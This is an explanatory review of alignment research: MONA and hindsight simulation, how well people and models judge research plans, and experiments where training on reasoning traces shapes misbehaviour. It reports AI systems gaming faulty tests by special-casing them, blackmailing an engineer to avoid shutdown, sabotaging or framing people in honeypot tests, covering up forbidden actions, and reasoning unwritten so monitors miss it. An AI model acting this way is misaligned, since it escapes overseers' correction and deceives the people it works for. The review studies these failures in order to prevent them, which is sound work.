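In the same month as MONA, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the opposite proposal in *RLHS*, short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". They had evaluators see simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice before judging it. Most chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they read it, so they may reward advice that only sounds good.

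Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether a cheap tent is waterproof, and the product description does not mention it. A confident "yes" will probably get a better rating than "I don't know". But if the rater first reads a simulated account of the tent leaking on the customer overnight, the honest "I don't know" looks better.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which an AI acted as a consultant, and in experiments with people. Their assistants served users' interests significantly better than assistants trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The benefit carried over to some extent to tasks the assistants weren't trained on. The researchers caution that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of decisions that unfold over many stages, and foresight is also hardest for those decisions.

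MONA would not prevent an agent from misleading a rater with one confident answer, because that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues reply that developers should find other ways to help overseers judge single steps, while keeping consequences out of the reward. Their loan experiment shows that an agent rewarded for consequences can learn to influence whatever produces them. In RLHS, a simulation produces the consequences, so an assistant might learn to write advice that makes the simulated customer sound pleased.

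Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training in a simulation is still safer than training in the real world in one respect, because it cannot reward an agent for exploiting anything the simulation leaves out. For a shop assistant, raters who mistake confidence for knowledge are probably the bigger danger, so hindsight seems worth its risks. The balance changes for an agent that can interfere with its own evaluation over many steps.

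### Judging research plans in advance

MONA depends on overseers who can recognise a good plan without seeing its results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a task where this is difficult, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

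Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another written for the same question, colleagues outside the pair shared that preference only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement reached 68% for the judgements that researchers then felt strongly confident about.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices, or 83% by a more common method that covers only 50 of the pairs. An overseer could not skip the difficult cases during training, so the lower figures may better indicate how consistent human approval would be.

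Models did worse, and chance could explain all of their scores. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Those 18 pairs most resemble an overseer's task of comparing possible next steps towards one goal.

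An overseer's systematic errors are more dangerous than its random ones. Random errors tend to average out over many approvals, but an agent rewarded by a judge that overvalues direct answers would learn to restate the question convincingly. Models trained to solve math problems have already learned to exploit the models that grade their steps.

The test may underestimate both people and models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and pointed out that the models could not search the web. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

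A more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the research. The answers counted as correct were experts' preferences, so a model that disagreed with them might have been right about which project would succeed. Forecasters judged on their method produced more persuasive explanations but less accurate forecasts, and experts could similarly approve a research plan that is persuasive but would not succeed.

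Models choose experiments much better when they can see results along the way. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed an experiment, had a separate coding agent run it, and used the result to plan the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert on each problem with less than half as much computing (2.3 times the efficiency, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

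The two tests use different models and tasks, so this does not show that feedback from experiments explains the difference. In any case, MONA would allow an agent to run an experiment, read the result and change its plan. But it would not use that result to reward the earlier decision to run the experiment, so an overseer would have to judge beforehand whether the experiment was worth running.

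## Models trained on right actions with bad or good reasons

Under MONA, an overseer can approve the right action without knowing why the agent chose it. The reason can still affect training, because developers often train a language model on both its written reasoning and its action. Two teams have tested how much this matters by training models only on acceptable actions and changing the reasoning that came with them.

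### Honest programs from a prompt that encouraged cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave programming problems to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each problem came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a faulty test expected the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails that test. The model could cheat by writing a program that "special-cases" the test, returning 20 for those three numbers and the smallest number for any others.

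The researchers prepared the training examples in three steps:

1. They added a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. It told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, or it would not be rewarded. With this prompt, the model special-cased tests 28% of the time.
2. They generated ten solutions to each problem and kept an honest one wherever there was one. A judging model looked for special-casing, and Azarbal then checked many of the solutions by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
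3. They deleted the system prompt and trained the model to reproduce the honest solutions, including the reasoning traces, as if it had written them in response to the problem alone.

After training only on honest programs, the model special-cased tests significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, it did so less often than before, as one would expect from honest examples.

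They also trained the model on dishonest solutions. Honest solutions without the prompt led to nearly as much special-casing as dishonest solutions with it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model trained with the prompt may learn to cheat only when told to. Dishonest solutions without the prompt led to the most special-casing.

### How honest examples could encourage cheating

Half of the 146 reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model identified the faulty test and wrote that it could add a condition to get around it if necessary, but then wrote a correct program. Most traces were less suspicious than this one. When Azarbal picked ten at random, two seemed suspicious and one was borderline.

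Training on a solution makes all of its text more likely, so the model learned to write honest programs, but also to think about passing the tests without being told to. The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose that models special-case tests only after writing about how to pass them, and that training halves the share of such traces that end in special-casing. If training also more than doubles the share of all traces that discuss how to pass the tests, special-casing becomes more common overall.

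| | Traces about passing the tests | Share of those that special-case | Special-casing overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely cheats, before | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Model that rarely cheats, after | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Model that often cheats, before | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Model that often cheats, after | 50% | 30% | 15% |

The same examples make the first model cheat more and the second cheat less. Azarbal and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o special-cased tests more often afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often done so before the training, did it less. But every model special-cased more when trained without the prompt than when trained with it. Honest examples with suspicious reasoning therefore do less good than they should, though they don't always make a model worse.

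### Whether the traces were responsible

The experiment did not include a model trained only on the programs, without the reasoning traces. If special-casing had risen in that model too, something other than the written reasoning would have been responsible. Azarbal agreed with readers of the post that this comparison would be valuable.

One alternative explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text has no visible connection to that trait. This seems to happen mainly between models with the same origin. GPT-4o-mini's solutions also affected other models, so Azarbal and colleagues concluded that the visible reasoning accounts for at least part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

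Another possibility is that filtering left an unusual set of problems. If a problem is easy to cheat on, the model may produce no honest solution to it, and the problem is removed. On the remaining problems, writing about the tests may be the closest the model comes to cheating, and training then reinforces it. This is less of a concern with ten attempts per problem, because even if the model cheats on a problem 90% of the time, it has a 65% chance of producing at least one honest solution.

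Mislabelled examples are a less likely explanation, because the researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task that didn't need a judge to label the model's choices. In that version, the model reasoned about a problem and then picked either an honest program or a special-cased one.

The experiment was small, with 146 examples of one kind of task. The researchers thought this mechanism almost certainly did not explain why leading models cheated at the time. Developers don't normally ask a model to cheat, discard the cases where it does, and then hide the request. But ordinary training could also lead a model to write more about how to satisfy its tests, even with a perfect detector of dishonest programs.

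In later work, Azarbal, Turner and other colleagues reversed the method. They had models write responses under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained them as if the prompts had allowed it. This made the models less likely to learn to exploit faulty rewards.

### The same method with better reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used much the same procedure in *Teaching Claude Why* to improve a model's behaviour. They wanted to correct a fault that the company had found by testing its Claude models with "honeypots", fictional situations that offer a model an unethical way to achieve its goal. In the best-known one, the model learns from company emails that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

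Most of the experiments used a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, and three honeypots, which are test scenarios with an incentive to misbehave. In these, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers then generated thousands of similar scenarios, collected the model's responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it had not misbehaved. Training on these responses reduced the rate only to 15%, although every example showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the test.

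Next, they added system prompts while collecting the responses. The most effective prompt described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, and objects openly to unjust rules but leaves the final decision to people. They again kept only responses that resisted the temptation, and removed the prompt before training. The rate fell to about 3%. Cutting every set to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

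| Training data | Average rate on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Right choices, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right choices with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Right choices with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Two of the training responses show what the prompt changed. In the response written without the prompt, an AI that inspects boats had a chance to sabotage a rival system. It refused, but spent most of the response on its own goals and the rival's failings. In the response written with the prompt, an AI had a chance to falsify performance data. It set out its obligations, called the performance measure inadequate, and planned to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels.

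The second AI had a better plan as well as better reasons. The filter checked only that a model had not taken the bait, so the responses could differ in what the model did instead. The drop from 15% to 3% is therefore good evidence for training on the whole improved response, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Training on close copies of a test may teach a model to pass that test and little else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval. The approval rule dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a new limit. It asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of that incident and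 suggests ways to speed up approval.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. This is surprising because the model never had to resist a temptation itself during this training. Afterwards, in the blackmail scenario, it wrote out five options and decided to accept the shutdown, partly because the company's leaders had the authority to order it. By contrast, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area.

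Rewriting the advice made a large difference. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so practice at giving advice about dilemmas wasn't enough. But a rewrite can change the recommendation and the tone as well as the reasons, and nobody tested these separately.

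The researchers also ran an automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not targeted. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on cases resembling the honeypots did not improve the audit results, even with 85 million tokens. The same problem appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

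This is the strongest evidence in the study that good explanations teach something general. If Anthropic had looked only at the honeypot scores, the two kinds of training would have seemed equally successful.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues next tried teaching the principles without any examples of an assistant at work. They had Claude write documents about its constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and trained a model on these before its ordinary chat training. They also added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents or stories was about blackmail.

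Stories can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. About 12,000 stories showed an AI handling criticism calmly, setting boundaries or getting through a difficult conversation. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

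When the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers, models remembered less of the constitution's content and made up more. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers' explanation is that models learn most of their knowledge from documents, whereas a chat may teach a model only that an assistant talks this way.

Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the improvements would survive reinforcement learning. Versions of a smaller model that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others throughout. However, the tasks were chosen to train harmlessness, so they rewarded the behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve. Rewarding a model for finishing a program or winning a sale could weaken that behaviour. The researchers do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in tasks that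 encourage it.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Good reasoning might work by showing the model what kind of character it is supposed to be. Kutasov and colleagues think the untrained model treated a honeypot as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in science fiction might. The success of the stories fits this account, as does one test in which the model misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

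On this view, the model may only need enough signs that it is playing a decent character, such as thoughtful explanations, and may not need to learn why blackmail is wrong. Researchers could test this by training a second model on responses that make the same choices in the same earnest tone but give bad ethical arguments. If the second model behaved just as well, the quality of the reasons would matter less than the character they suggest.

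Subliminal learning is also harder to rule out here than in the programming experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 trained on responses it had written itself, and the temporary prompt may have left traces in them that only a closely related model would pick up. Unlike Azarbal and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues did not repeat the main comparison on an unrelated model.

More varied training data also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their existing harmlessness tasks, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model improved slightly faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. Variety cannot explain why training on ethical reasoning worked so much better than training on right choices alone, since the situations were nearly identical. It could explain part of the advantage of the documents and the advice, which differed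 more from the model's other training.

### When the action itself is wrong

Written reasoning can also be useful when it leads to the wrong answer, the reverse of a flawed positive in mathematics. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model either on all 1,000 reasoning traces or on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The full set worked substantially better. They argue that the failed attempts still contained useful habits, such as breaking a problem down and checking intermediate results.

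But the full set was also more than twice as large and included more long attempts at hard problems. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,000 tokens in the full set, compared with 8,000 among the correct traces. Training on 421 traces picked at random from the full set would have been a fairer comparison. The result shows that discarding wrong answers can do more harm than good, but it doesn't show that training on wrong answers is harmless.

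The stated reason for a harmful action can change what a model learns from it. Researchers discovered "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to give dangerous advice or praise Nazis. This did not seem to happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the innocent reason had partly hidden the problem. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a question also mentioned an educational purpose. Other models were trained on bad behaviour along with an instruction that made it acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. They later misbehaved when given instructions of a similar form, even if these were harmless or had the opposite meaning. Including reasoning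 traces in the training reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

Good examples can likewise hide the misalignment that bad ones cause. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In a third experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the earlier coding tasks.

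These were small experiments, but people who work on released models have a similar concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months before that update.

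The two statements are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over further than other training, not that it carries over everywhere. Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 scored perfectly on the blackmail test, yet Lindsey mentions more recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Evidently, we can infer little about such cases from a perfect score on one family of tests.

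### Written reasons and the computation behind them

All these experiments changed what models wrote, which does not by itself show that the training also changed how they reached their decisions. In the honeypot and advice data, "reasoning" means the explanation in the visible response, because the researchers had switched off the separate reasoning trace.

Training adjusts a model's parameters in whatever way most easily makes the example text more likely. Suppose the model in an example refuses to blackmail an engineer and explains that blackmail would violate his privacy. The update might strengthen the part of the trained model's computation that tracks harm to other people, or it might instead strengthen a link between emails about an affair and a paragraph on privacy that ends in a refusal. Both changes would produce the same response in training, but only the first would help when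 the model finds a person's medical records.

Turner, who supervised the programming experiment, interprets its result as evidence that training reinforces the computations that led to an answer. The result more directly supports the narrower claim that training a model on written reasoning makes it write that reasoning more often and act accordingly. Training may strengthen a different computation from the one that first produced the text.

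Some of the training examples also show that a model's actions can differ from its written reasons. In a problem about the largest of three numbers, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the faulty tests. It then wrote a correct program with no such exception, although someone who read only the trace would have expected it to cheat.

The Claude models trained on constitution documents gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. Adding high-quality examples of Claude's values to the chat training did not close this gap, and it was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn to describe a set of values without fully adopting them as its own. But models that remembered more of the constitution also resorted to blackmail less, so the knowledge probably influenced their behavior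 somewhat.

Written reasoning may become a poorer guide as models improve. Penalising a model for what it writes in its trace can make the trace less informative, because the model may keep a plan but stop writing about it. Even without a penalty, newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

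Lindsey's team therefore wants to rely more on methods that examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Such methods could help test how training on good reasons changes a model. Researchers could compare two models that both refuse to blackmail the engineer, one trained on refusals alone and one on refusals with explanations, and look for differences in what they compute before writing anything. They could then alter those computations to see whether the refusals depend on them.
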